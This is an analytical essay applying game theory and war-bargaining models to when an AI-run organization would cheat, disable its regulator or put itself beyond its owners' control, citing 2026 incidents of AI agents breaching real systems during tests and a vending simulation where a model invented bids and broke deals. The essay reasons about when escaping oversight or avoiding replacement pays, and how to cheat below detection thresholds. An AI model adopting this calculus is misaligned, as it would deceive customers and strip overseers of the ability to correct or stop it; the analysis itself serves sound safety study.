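# How growing capability changes what an AI-run organization can gain from a single breach

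## What is the largest gain from one breach, and why does it decide whether good conduct lasts?

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or armed force in which AI systems make most of the decisions and do most of the work, with little day-to-day human direction. Economists have long explained that firms keep promises no court enforces because a firm that cheats loses years of future business. This reasoning applies to any organization, including an AI-run one, only while the loss outweighs whatever the organization could gain by misbehaving once.

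Suppose an AI-run firm processes card payments for several thousand shops and honestly earns €10 million a year. It could overcharge a large customer and gain €2 million. It could copy a rival's data and make €60 million from it. Or it could break into the systems the financial regulator uses to supervise it and corrupt them so badly that the regulator can neither prove an offence nor withdraw the firm's licence. The gain from that last option is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on what the firm could do afterwards.

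No firm today quite fits the description, though some come close. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes two Helsinki-based biotech founders who put an AI agent in charge of building a laboratory on a budget of roughly $500,000, and a start-up with no employees that had a drug in animal testing. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) covers Skyfall AI, a start-up that plans to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue. These accounts come from founders and investors describing their own circle, and in each case people still own the business and choose its aims. The law may not require much more human involvement than that. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an automated tax-preparation company and argues that, once the software outperforms human tax specialists, directors could probably meet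 their duties by doing little more than checking that it is up to date.

A breach here means one act, or one connected campaign, that breaks a law, contract or instruction binding on the organization. The term does not imply guilt. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and that a human founder may be hard to hold liable for them, but that agents acting in the world will still either comply with the law or violate it. Detection occurs when someone able to act on the breach learns of it. Punishment is any loss that follows, from departing customers to a forced shutdown. Entrenchment means reaching a position where courts, customers, rivals or governments can no longer punish or remove the organization.

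### Repeated games and the discount factor

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes a seller and a buyer who each gain 5 if the seller delivers high quality and the buyer buys. If the seller delivers low quality to a buyer who has paid, the seller gains 10 and the buyer loses 5. If they meet only once, the seller does best by cheating. The buyer can work this out and stays away, so both get nothing instead of 5 each.

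In a repeated game, the players face the same choice again and again, and each can respond to what the other did before. The buyer can now keep buying until cheated and then never buy again, a rule game theorists call the grim strategy. A seller who cheats still collects 10 today but gives up 5 in every later round.

The rule works only if neither side knows which round is the last. When the last round is known, the seller cheats in it because there are no future sales to protect. The buyer foresees this and will not buy in that round, however the seller behaved earlier. The seller therefore has no future sales to protect in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so good conduct never begins.

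A test that observers have taken as a warning about AI-run firms is a poor guide to a firm that expects to carry on. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, a simulation from the company Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182 in a competitive run while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The theory predicts cheating when a business has a last day, and this one closes after a year.

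When there is no known last round, the seller has to weigh money now against money later. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit received a period later. With d = 0.95 and a period of one year, €1 due next year is worth 95 cents today and €1 due in two years about 90 cents. Impatience, interest or the risk that the relationship ends can make d less than 1. *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, treats d as the chance that another round takes place, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d), or 20 when d is 0.95. A constant chance of ending has the same effect as discounting, as Rasmusen shows, but a fixed final date does not, however distant it is.

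### The basic condition

Let h be the organization's honest profit per period and g the extra gain from a single breach. Assume that others discover the breach before the next period and that the organization earns nothing afterwards. (Slower detection raises the gain, since the cheating goes on for longer.)

Staying honest for ever is worth h + hd + hd² + …, which adds up to h/(1 − d). Breaching now is worth h + g, and then nothing. Good conduct therefore pays if

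g ≤ h × d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.95 the fraction is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so a one-off gain of up to 19 periods' honest profit is not worth taking. For the payments firm the limit is €190 million, so neither the overcharging nor the data theft would be worth committing. In Rasmusen's example, where g and h are both 5, the seller stays honest for any d of at least 0.5, so only a very impatient seller would cheat.

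The limit is sensitive to d. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance each year that the firm's owners will shut it down or replace the AI systems that run it, and that those systems place no value on profits after that. The discount factor d then falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the limit falls to about 5.9 years' profit, or €59 million. The €60 million theft is now slightly more profitable than continued good conduct.

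The idea goes back to Klein and Leffler (1981), who asked in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* when customers can enforce quality if their only threat is to leave. They concluded that the discounted stream of profits a firm would lose by cheating must exceed its one-time gain. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, which corresponds to a d of about 0.952, a price high enough to keep firms honest exists as long as a cheating firm does not expand its output by more than 20 times what it would honestly have produced. Twenty is 1/r, where r is the interest rate, and this equals d/(1 − d) when d = 1/(1 + r). Klein and Leffler assumed that managers care only about wealth, not honesty itself, so the condition describes what self-interest alone will support. An organization that valued honesty for its own sake could stay honest well past the limit.

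Two of their assumptions look shaky for AI-run firms. The first concerns h, the extra profit an honest firm earns. When competition pushes prices down to cost, h is zero, and Klein and Leffler conclude that firms will always cheat. Customers have to pay a premium to get honesty (in Rasmusen's version, at 5 per cent interest, 5 per cent above the cost of production). So capable rivals may compete away the profits that give an AI-run firm a reason to behave, even though they might be expected to keep it in line. Klein and Leffler partly answer this by noting that firms can spend the premium on assets, such as a brand name, that are worthless outside the business. A firm with thin profits overall may then still have a good deal to lose.

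Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced firm cannot return to the industry under a new name. But founders quoted in The Irish Times say that anyone can now start a company without capital or employees, and an AI-run firm might return even more easily. If a firm that cheats can earn v per period under its new name, the limit becomes (h − v) × d/(1 − d). If v is half of h, the limit falls from 19 periods' profit to 9.5.

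### Why only the best breach counts

An organization with many ways to breach needs only one that is worthwhile. The condition must therefore hold for the largest reachable gain, which is the value of the best breach open to the organization at a given time, adjusted for its chance of success. If the organization is deterred from a thousand frauds worth €2 million each, an auditor can conclude that the limit is above €2 million, but not that it is above the value of the best breach.

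This is easy to miss because good records look alike. Rasmusen distinguishes a firm that behaves well to protect its reputation from one that would behave well even if cheating had no consequences for it. Below the limit, the two act identically. Years of clean accounts from the payments firm are what one would expect from either an honest organization or a dishonest one that has not yet been able to take more than €190 million.

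The grim strategy takes away an organization's whole future for a small offence as well as a large one, so an organization that is going to cheat at all gains most by cheating as much as it can. Klein and Leffler's cheating firm therefore expands production in the one period before customers find out, and sells as many low-quality goods as possible at the high price. Milder penalties for minor offences would remove this incentive, but they would not deter a breach worth more than everything the organization has, because no punishment can take more than that.

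Restraint can therefore end without any change in the organization's aims. Klein's *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996) says that a contract has a "self-enforcing range" and that one party exploits the other when market conditions change enough to move the relationship outside it. Growing capability could have the same effect. If better AI systems raise the payments firm's best breach from €60 million to €250 million while its honest profit stays the same, the firm crosses the limit, and its past conduct would have given no warning. If honest profit grows in the same proportion, the firm stays where it was. The ratio of the gain from a breach (g) to honest profit (h) is what matters, so an argument that capable systems could steal more is incomplete without an account of what they could earn honestly.

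### Ordinary and entrenching breaches

All of this assumes that someone can still punish the organization after the breach. That is true of an ordinary breach, however large. A €500 million theft that ends in prosecution and closure is ordinary, even though it exceeds the payments firm's limit and would therefore be profitable. After an entrenching breach, nobody is able to punish the organization, so the calculation changes.

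Suppose the payments firm disables its regulator for good and afterwards earns H per period instead of nothing. The breach is then worth h + g + H × d/(1 − d), while good conduct is worth h + h × d/(1 − d). Whenever H is larger than h, the breach is worth more, even if g is zero and the firm takes no money on the day. This is because the firm no longer risks losing the future profits that held it back.

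Greater patience strengthens restraint against ordinary breaches, but it also increases the gain from entrenchment. When d rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the limit for ordinary breaches rises from 19 periods' honest profit to 99. With H three times h, the same change raises the advantage of entrenchment over good conduct from 38 periods' honest profit to 198. A long-lived, far-sighted organization is therefore the safest kind to deal with while somebody can punish it, but it also has the most to gain from making sure that nobody can. These figures treat success as certain, which it would seldom be. The break-even probability is the chance of success above which a breach beats continued good conduct.

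Klein and Leffler's model does not cover this case. It assumes that there is no theft and that a government protects property, so it takes for granted the regulator that the payments firm would disable. A breach would entrench the firm only if everyone who could punish it failed at the same time. If the firm disabled only one regulator, shops could still move to another processor, courts could still freeze accounts, and other governments could still act.

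One position holds that growing capability brings such a breach within reach, because faster, better coordinated and more competent AI systems could finish it before anyone detects and stops them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that restraint would then disappear. It says humans keep promises largely because a good reputation is useful among people who will deal with one another again, and because evolution turned that into a sense of honour that AI systems are unlikely to share. It concludes that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that nobody can punish has no practical reason to keep its word either. The page cites European colonists who broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and it allows that weaker AIs may keep their deals. This is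 a good argument about what follows entrenchment, but it assumes that humans already face a system they cannot punish, so it does little to show that an organization among equals could reach that position.

The opposing position denies that step, because rivals, auditors and regulators will have capable AI too. A breach big enough to overcome all of them would need many stages and participants, and detection at any one point could expose it. On this view every breach stays ordinary, the gain stays small, and the basic condition still holds. The argument is weakest in assuming that the victims survive the first attack and can still find the attacker and its assets. A new kind of weapon, or resources hidden where rivals cannot look, could make that assumption false.

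The two sides can agree on every formula above, but they disagree about whether the payments firm could disable its regulator and hold off the shops, the courts and the other processors before one of them noticed and acted.

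## When does greater capability make a breach worth the risk?

The payments firm needs only a good enough chance of holding off the shops, the courts and the other processors for a breach to be worth the risk. How good that chance must be depends on Vh, the value of continued good conduct, Ve, the value of its position after entrenchment, and Vf, the value of what remains after a failed breach.

If the breach succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p × Ve + (1 − p) × Vf. That beats good conduct when

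p > (Vh − Vf)/(Ve − Vf).

The expression on the right is the break-even probability. Its numerator is what the organization loses by trying and failing, and its denominator is the difference in payoff between success and failure.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI would turn on people depends mainly on what it expects from cooperation compared with aggression. An AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, therefore has less motive to fight, as well as less chance of winning, than one that could be confident. Carlsmith, in an essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, gives a human example. An employee thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. If keeping her job is worth 100 to her and getting caught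 is worth 0, the theft is worth attempting only if life on the run is worth more than 200, because she has only a 50% chance of getting it.

Carlsmith also counts what she would have to do along the way, such as lying, which she may dislike whether or not she succeeds. That dislike adds to the numerator. Whether AI systems have such dislikes, or want power in the first place, is a separate question that the cases below leave out.

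### The ratio of the prizes

| Case | Vh | Ve | Vf | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Both prizes double | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Good conduct doubles, entrenchment grows tenfold | 200 | 10,000 | 0 | 2% |
| Good conduct grows fivefold, entrenchment doubles | 500 | 2,000 | 0 | 25% |
| Starting prizes, but failure leaves half the honest value | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.3% |

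An organization that becomes twice as good at everything still needs a 10 per cent chance of success for a breach to be worth the risk. Suppose its actual chance stays at 6 per cent. It stays honest at the start and after the even doubling. But if the gains from entrenchment grow tenfold while the gains from good conduct only double, the chance it needs falls below 6 per cent and it breaches, even though it has become no better at beating its victims.

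Greater capability can weaken restraint by raising Ve faster than Vh, or by raising the chance of success. As with ordinary breaches, growth has no effect on restraint if it raises both prizes at the same rate and doesn't shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

There is some reason to expect the ratio to move the wrong way, because capable rivals may hold honest profit down while the amount an entrenched organization could take grows with the whole economy. But extra wealth may matter less to an organization the more it has. If it values money by the square root of the amount, the 10 per cent in the table becomes 32 per cent and the 2 per cent becomes 14 per cent. The direction of the change is the same, but such an organization needs much better odds.

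Suppose entrenchment would triple the payments firm's yearly profit to €30 million, the firm steals nothing on the day, and a failed attempt still leaves it the current year's €10 million. Good conduct is then worth €200 million, successful entrenchment €580 million and failure €10 million, so the firm breaks even if the attempt has a one in three chance of success. This probability equals honest profit divided by entrenched profit, because the discount factor multiplies both and cancels out. Raising d from 0.95 to 0.99 made entrenchment far more attractive when success was certain, but here it leaves the break-even probability at one third, because a more patient firm also loses more by failing.

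Other details do change the chance of success the firm needs. If it copies its rival's data in the same campaign, and keeps the €60 million even when the attack on the regulator fails, a 23 per cent chance is enough. If there is a one in ten chance each year that the owners close the firm or replace its AI systems, good conduct is worth only about €69 million. If entrenchment removed that risk and added nothing to yearly profit, the firm would need a 31 per cent chance. An organization can thus have a strong reason to put itself beyond its owners' control even if it doesn't expect to earn more each year afterwards.

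### When failure costs little

In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat an attack by one AI on another as a choice of this kind. The penalties they list for a failed attack include retaliation and the loss of trade with the intended victim. If failure has no penalty, Vf equals Vh, the break-even probability is zero, and any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. They conclude that an AI will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

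That strong conclusion depends on their judgement that victory is worth far more to an AI than peace, but the point about penalties holds without that judgement. Suppose the payments firm could return under a new name after a failed attempt and earn half its former profit. Failure would leave it with €105 million instead of €10 million, and the chance of success it needs would fall from one in three to one in five. If a regulator can close a company but cannot find the same AI systems when they open another, closure is a weaker penalty than the regulator thinks.

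Carlsmith considers the opposite extreme, where success is nearly certain. The severity of failure then no longer affects the decision, which depends only on whether Ve is larger than Vh.

Honest conduct may also be worth very little to the systems that make the decision. One reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that AI systems would place a value very close to zero on their best harmless alternative, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. If Vh is 5 and Ve is 1,000, a half per cent chance of success is enough to justify a breach, and the threat of fines or closure adds almost no deterrence because the organization has almost nothing it minds losing. Whether Vh is this low depends on the systems' aims. The organization's profits can't settle the question, because the systems running a firm with excellent prospects may not care about those prospects.

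### Growing honest profits

If the systems do care about the firm's prospects, growth is the main reason to expect greater capability to strengthen good conduct. When honest profit grows by a rate r each period, next year's profit is h(1 + r), and its present value is h × d(1 + r). The same factor applies again for each later year. Growth therefore works exactly like extra patience, and the limit on ordinary breaches becomes

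h × d(1 + r)/(1 − d(1 + r)).

With d = 0.95 and r = 0.02, the effective discount factor is 0.969, and the limit rises from 19 periods of honest profit to about 31. For the payments firm, this raises the limit from €190 million to about €313 million, so a €250 million breach that would be profitable for a firm with no growth is unprofitable for this one.

This is a suspiciously large effect for a modest rate of growth. At 5 per cent growth the limit is 399 periods' profit, and at about 5.3 per cent it becomes infinite. These figures don't show that a fast-growing firm is incorruptible, because they rely on the unsafe assumption that growth lasts for ever. If the 2 per cent growth lasts ten years and then stops, the limit is only about 22 periods' profit.

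The limit depends on expected growth, and expectations can change overnight. Suppose the payments firm's AI systems cut their growth forecast from 2 per cent to zero. The limit drops at once from €313 million to €190 million, and the €250 million breach becomes worthwhile, although this year's profit has not changed.

Growth deters an entrenching breach only if that growth depends on good conduct. When honest and entrenched profits grow at the same rate, the payments firm still needs a one in three chance of success to make the breach worthwhile. If honest profit grows at 2 per cent a year and entrenched profit stays flat, perhaps because customers and suppliers avoid a firm that has broken the rules, it needs a 55 per cent chance. If only entrenched profit grows, it needs a 20 per cent chance.

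### Temporary peaks

A temporary burst of growth has the opposite effect. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, in which each firm keeps its price high on the understanding that the others will do the same. Keeping to this understanding is bad for customers, but the arithmetic resembles that of the payments firm. A firm that cuts its price very slightly takes the whole market for one period, gaining the shares of the other N − 1 firms. The others then sell at cost for ever, so the cheat loses its future profits.

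Demand in the model rises and falls at random, and everyone can see its current level. A boom therefore raises the reward for cheating today, while the punishment stays the same because it depends on average future profits. Suppose there are eleven firms and d is 0.95. Cheating gains a firm ten times its current profit and costs it 19 times its average profit, so it pays once current profit exceeds 1.9 times the average. (These figures ignore the profit the group gives up to keep its members in line, which lowers the average a little.) The group's best response is to lower its price in a boom, which reduces the gain from undercutting it.

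The payments firm would face a similar problem if it held its customers' money. Suppose the most it could steal is €150 million in an ordinary week and €250 million in the week before Christmas. That amount would be below its €190 million limit for most of the year but above it in December. If the whole business grew by two-thirds permanently, yearly profit would rise to about €17 million and the limit to about €317 million, so the same €250 million would be safe. A regulator could cap the balance the firm may hold in December, which would serve the same purpose as the oligopoly's price cut.

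Rotemberg and Saloner supported the model with price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which happened when demand was high. They also found that cement prices tended to fall when the economy grew, which surprised them because the usual view was that price wars come with recessions. A later test across manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it did find that prices moved against the business cycle more in industries with high margins, as the model predicts. These studies, all of firms run by people, give some evidence that temporary peaks in demand strain cooperation, but less evidence that they break it.

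The risk that an AI-run organization will commit a breach is most worrying when its AI is briefly much better than anyone else's. During that time, it could gain an unusual amount from a breach, while its prospects if it stays honest look ordinary because rivals will soon catch up.

### Waiting and closing windows

The break-even probability compares a breach today with permanent good conduct, but an organization can also behave well today and breach later. Suppose an organization earns 5 a year honestly and its yearly discount factor is d = 0.95, so permanent good conduct is worth 100. Entrenchment is worth 1,000 and failure is worth nothing. If a breach today has a 12 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 120, which is more than the value of permanent good conduct.

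Suppose, though, that the chance will be 20 per cent next year. If the organization waits, it collects 5 this year and then takes a gamble worth 200, or 190 today, for a total of 195. That is much better than the 120 from acting now. Waiting is better here if next year's chance is above 12.1 per cent, so even a slight improvement is worth waiting for. If the chance will instead fall to 5 per cent, a breach next year would not be worth attempting, and the organization does best to act now.

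An organization whose chances of a successful breach keep improving may pass the break-even point and still not commit one for years, because waiting improves its odds. The danger comes when the improvement slows, or somewhat sooner if the organization is impatient. For example, if there is a one in ten chance each year that the owners will replace the organization's AI systems, next year's odds of success must be above 13.5 per cent to justify waiting.

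A shrinking lead can also make a breach worth the risk for an organization that is unlikely to succeed at it. Suppose the chance of success is 8 per cent, which makes a breach worth 80, while good conduct is worth 100. Rivals then begin to catch up, and the organization expects them to take much of its business, which cuts the value of good conduct to 60. The breach is now worth more than good conduct, though it is no more likely to succeed than before.

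Political scientists have studied this problem between states, which no higher authority can hold to an agreement. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when war destroys part of what they are fighting over, so that some settlement would always leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to limit its demands later.

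In an invented example, two states divide a benefit worth 1 a year, and with d = 0.95 the whole stream is worth 20. The declining state would win a war today with a probability of 0.7, but only 0.4 from next year on. War costs each side 4, and the winner takes the benefit for good. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 4, or 10, to the declining state. A war next year would be worth only 0.4 × 20 − 4, or 4, so the rising state will then offer it no more than 0.2 a year, which is also worth 4. Even if the rising state concedes everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.8.

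So the declining state attacks, although a permanent split of 60 to 40 in its favour would give it 12 and its rival 8. The rising state would also prefer that split, since it can expect only 2 from the war. But both sides know that it would demand more once it had grown stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. An AI-run firm about to lose its lead is in much the same position, since ordinary competition from its rivals is enough to give it a motive for a breach, even if it expects them to obey the law.

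Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several other kinds of conflict. Each party can use force to "lock in" its expected share of some continuing benefit, but doing so destroys part of the benefit, and that share changes over time. Bargaining fails when the change from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would jointly save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the benefit, and the states value the future almost as much as the present, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough. Applied to AI, Powell's result suggests that a sudden change in who is ahead is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, because a slow change leaves time to adjust the terms.

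Organizations that are falling behind can also feel pressure to breach. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds. The others lose their chance to act as the leader gains power, so the organization most tempted to breach may be one that expects to be powerless soon.

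History gives this idea qualified support. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon cites, argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In July 1914 European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had stayed at peace with the same weapons until then. This suggests that a change in prospects matters more than a constant temptation to strike first.

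When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately. Russia had refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Fearon uses the case to show how private information leads to war, since Japan knew much better than Russia how good its army was and could not reveal this without spoiling its plans. Regulators could likewise underestimate an AI-run organization, which will usually know its own abilities better than they do and may have reason to hide them.

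Growing power does not always lead a state to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should keep the peace while its power grows, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising. A state may do this if it expects others to stop its rise. An AI-run organization could likewise expect a new law or a forced break-up to stop its growth, so improving capability alone would not guarantee that it would wait.

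### Where the analogy with states is weak

Fearon compares hostile states to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a fair fight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated encounters don't help, because the loser of the first fight would be dead. Firms, however, normally have courts to enforce their agreements. A payments firm that is losing its lead can sell itself to a rival or license its software on a long contract, and a court will make the buyer pay. The firm can therefore still profit from its lead after losing it, so the pressure to act now is much weaker. The analogy fits better when the breach is aimed at the courts or regulators themselves, or when the organization is an armed force.

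Breaches and wars also differ in how much they destroy, which makes the comparison with states too reassuring. In Powell's account, many rivals stay at peace because war is ruinous, but a covert breach of computer systems might destroy very little. If a breach destroys 2 per cent of what is at stake, the shift in power that makes it worthwhile falls from 25 percentage points to about 2.

Fearon's model also assumes that the winner of a war gets its way in every later period, and Powell's that force can lock in a share. Applied to an AI-run organization, both assume that entrenchment is possible. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly argue in *The Armed Peace* that the theory, as applied to states, does not explain how fighting solves the problem that caused it. An AI-run firm that committed a crime to cripple one rival would still be losing its lead if others kept catching up. The models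 can help predict when such a firm would strike if a single attack were enough to secure its lead, but they cannot show that it would be.

Finally, it is harder to tell whose opportunity to act is running out. An AI-run firm may be growing while its owners plan to replace the AI systems that run it with a newer model. Systems that share their successors' aims can wait, as a rising state can, but those that don't may have only a few months to act, even if the firm's prospects are good.

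## Does speed favour the organization that cheats or those who must catch it?

AI systems that have only a few months to act must finish a breach before anyone stops them. Entrenchment time and detection time both run from the start of a breach, one until entrenchment and the other until detection. Response time runs from detection until somebody stops or punishes the breach. A breach entrenches the organization only if

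entrenchment time < detection time + response time.

Suppose the payments firm needs 60 days to disable its regulator and hold off the shops, the courts and the other processors. The regulator takes 30 days to notice and another 10 to freeze the firm's accounts, so the attempt fails on day 40. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the firm needs six days and the regulator needs four, so the attempt still fails. The firm wins only if AI speeds up the breach more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up the regulator's response.

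In practice the firm cannot know when the regulator will notice. Suppose 30 days is an average and the chance of discovery is the same every day. A 60-day breach then succeeds if it goes unnoticed for the first 50 days, because after that the regulator has too little time to act. That has about a 19 per cent chance of happening. In the earlier example where entrenchment tripled its profit, the firm needed a one in three chance, so the breach is not worth attempting unless the firm can finish it in about six weeks. Dividing all these times by ten would not change the odds.

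The two sides are unlikely to speed up equally, because some steps take the same time however fast anyone thinks. Suppose everything becomes ten times faster except the response, which still takes ten days because a judge must hear both sides. The firm now needs six days, so it succeeds even if the regulator notices on the first day. But the firm may have slow steps too. If it must wait 45 days for shops' contracts with other processors to expire, and the regulator now takes three days on average to notice and at most one to act, the firm's chance of success is less than one in a million.

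So speed favours the side with fewer steps that it cannot hurry. A legislature could let the regulator freeze accounts without waiting for a judge, then justify the freeze at a hearing afterwards. The regulator would sometimes freeze the accounts of honest firms, and the harm from such mistakes matters a good deal.

### How delay raises ordinary gains

In an ordinary breach, delay matters because the organization can go on taking money until the punishment comes. Suppose cheating brings in g extra per period for T periods, after which the organization earns nothing. The extra income is worth g + gd + … + gd^(T−1), which adds up to g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d). The honest profit it gives up, from period T onwards, is worth h × d^T/(1 − d). Good conduct therefore pays if

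g ≤ h × d^T/(1 − d^T).

When T is 1 this is the basic condition again. With d = 0.95 the limits are as follows.

| Periods before punishment (T) | Largest extra gain per period that good conduct can withstand | Present value of the whole gain at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 times honest profit | 19 periods' profit |
| 4 | 4.4 times | 16.3 periods' profit |
| 12 | 1.2 times | 10.8 periods' profit |

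A fraud worth €20 million a year, twice the payments firm's honest profit, is a bad idea if it will last one year but pays off if it will last eight.

The last column falls much more slowly than the middle one. The organization has somewhat less reason to avoid a punishment that comes later, but delay matters mainly because it gives the organization more periods in which to cheat. Quick detection is therefore a much stronger defence against a slow leak than against a sudden theft. If the firm takes everything in an afternoon and then returns to honest work, discovery after four years instead of one only lowers the limit from €190 million to €163 million.

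Ordinary gains, like the outcome of the race, depend largely on the relative speed of the firm and its auditors. A firm that siphons off money ten times as fast, but whose auditors notice ten times as soon, gets away with about the same total. If the firm alone speeds up, auditors who would have caught the theft early don't notice it until it is over.

### When quick reactions weaken enforcement

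The delay formula assumes that others eventually recognize the cheating, in which case quicker reactions always help because they shorten T. But customers and regulators often see only a noisy sign of what a firm has done, such as a run of complaints that might be bad luck.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes that people tend to call "faster": a lower interest rate, a shorter period before each party can change its choice, and a shorter delay before information about past actions is released. When everyone sees exactly what everyone else did, the three are equivalent and all help cooperation. When they see only noisy signals of each other's actions, a lower interest rate still helps, but if the rate is already low, the other two changes make cooperation harder.

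An invented example shows why. Suppose the payments firm gains an extra two years' profit for every year in which it cheats. Its customers see only the yearly number of complaints, which is high in one honest year out of ten and in six cheating years out of ten. Cheating thus raises the chance of a bad year, meaning one with many complaints, by 50 percentage points, so a bad year has to cost the firm four years' profit on average to cancel the gain. Customers could impose that cost by leaving for good after about one bad year in three. An honest firm would still have a bad year one time in ten, losing an average of 0.4 years' profit annually, and its business would be worth 12 years' profit instead of 20. That is a large loss to bad luck, but the firm would still rather be honest and in business.

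Now suppose the firm decides every week whether to cheat, and customers react every week. A week of cheating earns the firm two extra weeks' profit, but one week's complaints reveal very little about whether it cheated. If the weeks vary independently, an honest firm has a bad week 10 per cent of the time and a cheating firm about 14 per cent of the time. Each bad week would have to cost the firm 50 weeks' profit to cancel the gain. An honest firm would then lose, on average, five weeks' profit for every week it worked, so no firm could stay in business. Customers could react only to exceptionally bad weeks, but these are so rare that even the threat of losing the whole business would deter too little.

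Pearce and colleagues found that holding information back and releasing it in batches can help. One punishment at the end of a batch then deters cheating in every week the batch covers, and honest firms suffer fewer false alarms. How soon customers can safely react also depends on the kind of signal. Some signals are accidents that cheating makes more likely. If a cheating firm sets off an alarm sixty times as often as an honest one, that ratio is much the same over a week as over a year, so customers can safely react at once. Other signals are successes that cheating makes rarer, such as glowing reviews. Most weeks pass without one even at an honest firm, so a week without one is almost no evidence of cheating.

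A later result is more encouraging. Levine (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that noisy public signals can support almost any outcome that is better for each player than what it could secure alone, as long as the players care enough about the future. This is consistent with the earlier result because the theorem applies to more patient players with the same signals, whereas acting more often makes each signal less informative. The theorem also requires that observers can tell one player's cheating from another's.

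This suggests that speed itself can help an AI-run organization cheat. A firm that can change its conduct every minute can cheat in amounts too small for any rating or review to detect. Customers can respond by judging it on a longer record, which works well enough against overcharging. But a breach that entrenches the firm may be over before the record is long enough to judge. Against such breaches, a regulator needs alarms that almost never go off at honest firms, because only those are reliable enough to act on immediately.

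### Cases from 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into, or tried to break into, several real organizations. Most of these cases were tests that went wrong. They give some idea of how quickly people notice misconduct by AI systems, though none involved an AI-run firm cheating for profit.

Companies often detect a breach long before they disclose it, sometimes by months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's own tests. The dates for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, come from its *Incident Report* (2026). The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers Google's Gemini, the Australian portal and the Canadian archive. The main account of the start-up Cathedral's test against Anthropic is TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic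 in 12 hours*.

| Case | Start | Detection | Disclosure | Who noticed | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in tests, three organizations | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in its own test records | Login credentials, several hundred rows of company data, access to further systems |
| Google's Gemini in tests, three companies | May | No date given | 18 September | Unclear; Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked | Access to the companies' systems |
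| Attempts on Library and Archives Canada, origin uncertain | 28 May and 9 June | No date given | 28 September | Transluce, an outside research lab | Apparently nothing |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | No date given | 24 September | Unclear | Access to a portal of aggregate data, no personal information |
| AISI's 122 test runs | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI's security monitoring | Limited effects, no harm found |
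| Cathedral's test of Anthropic | No date given | No date given | By 28 October | Anthropic's monitoring, for part of the activity | Meeting transcripts, pay details, internal messages, some customer contacts |

None of these cases entrenched anyone, since courts, customers and governments can still act against every company involved. The table also doesn't show how long entrenchment would take, because the agents were not seeking a lasting position. Anthropic says it saw no evidence in its own cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The cases are evidence only about how much time others need to notice and respond.

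Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident and less than a day to respond. It started looking only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organizations. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, and it could act that quickly because it had the power to stop them itself.

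An organization that breached on purpose would not search its own records and report itself, so what the victims knew is a better guide to how long it could go unnoticed. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing until it contacted them.

During one of the tests, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and the registry's automatic security systems removed it within about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model had used what it collected from one of them to get further into a security company. The removal stopped that part of the campaign, but the rest continued.

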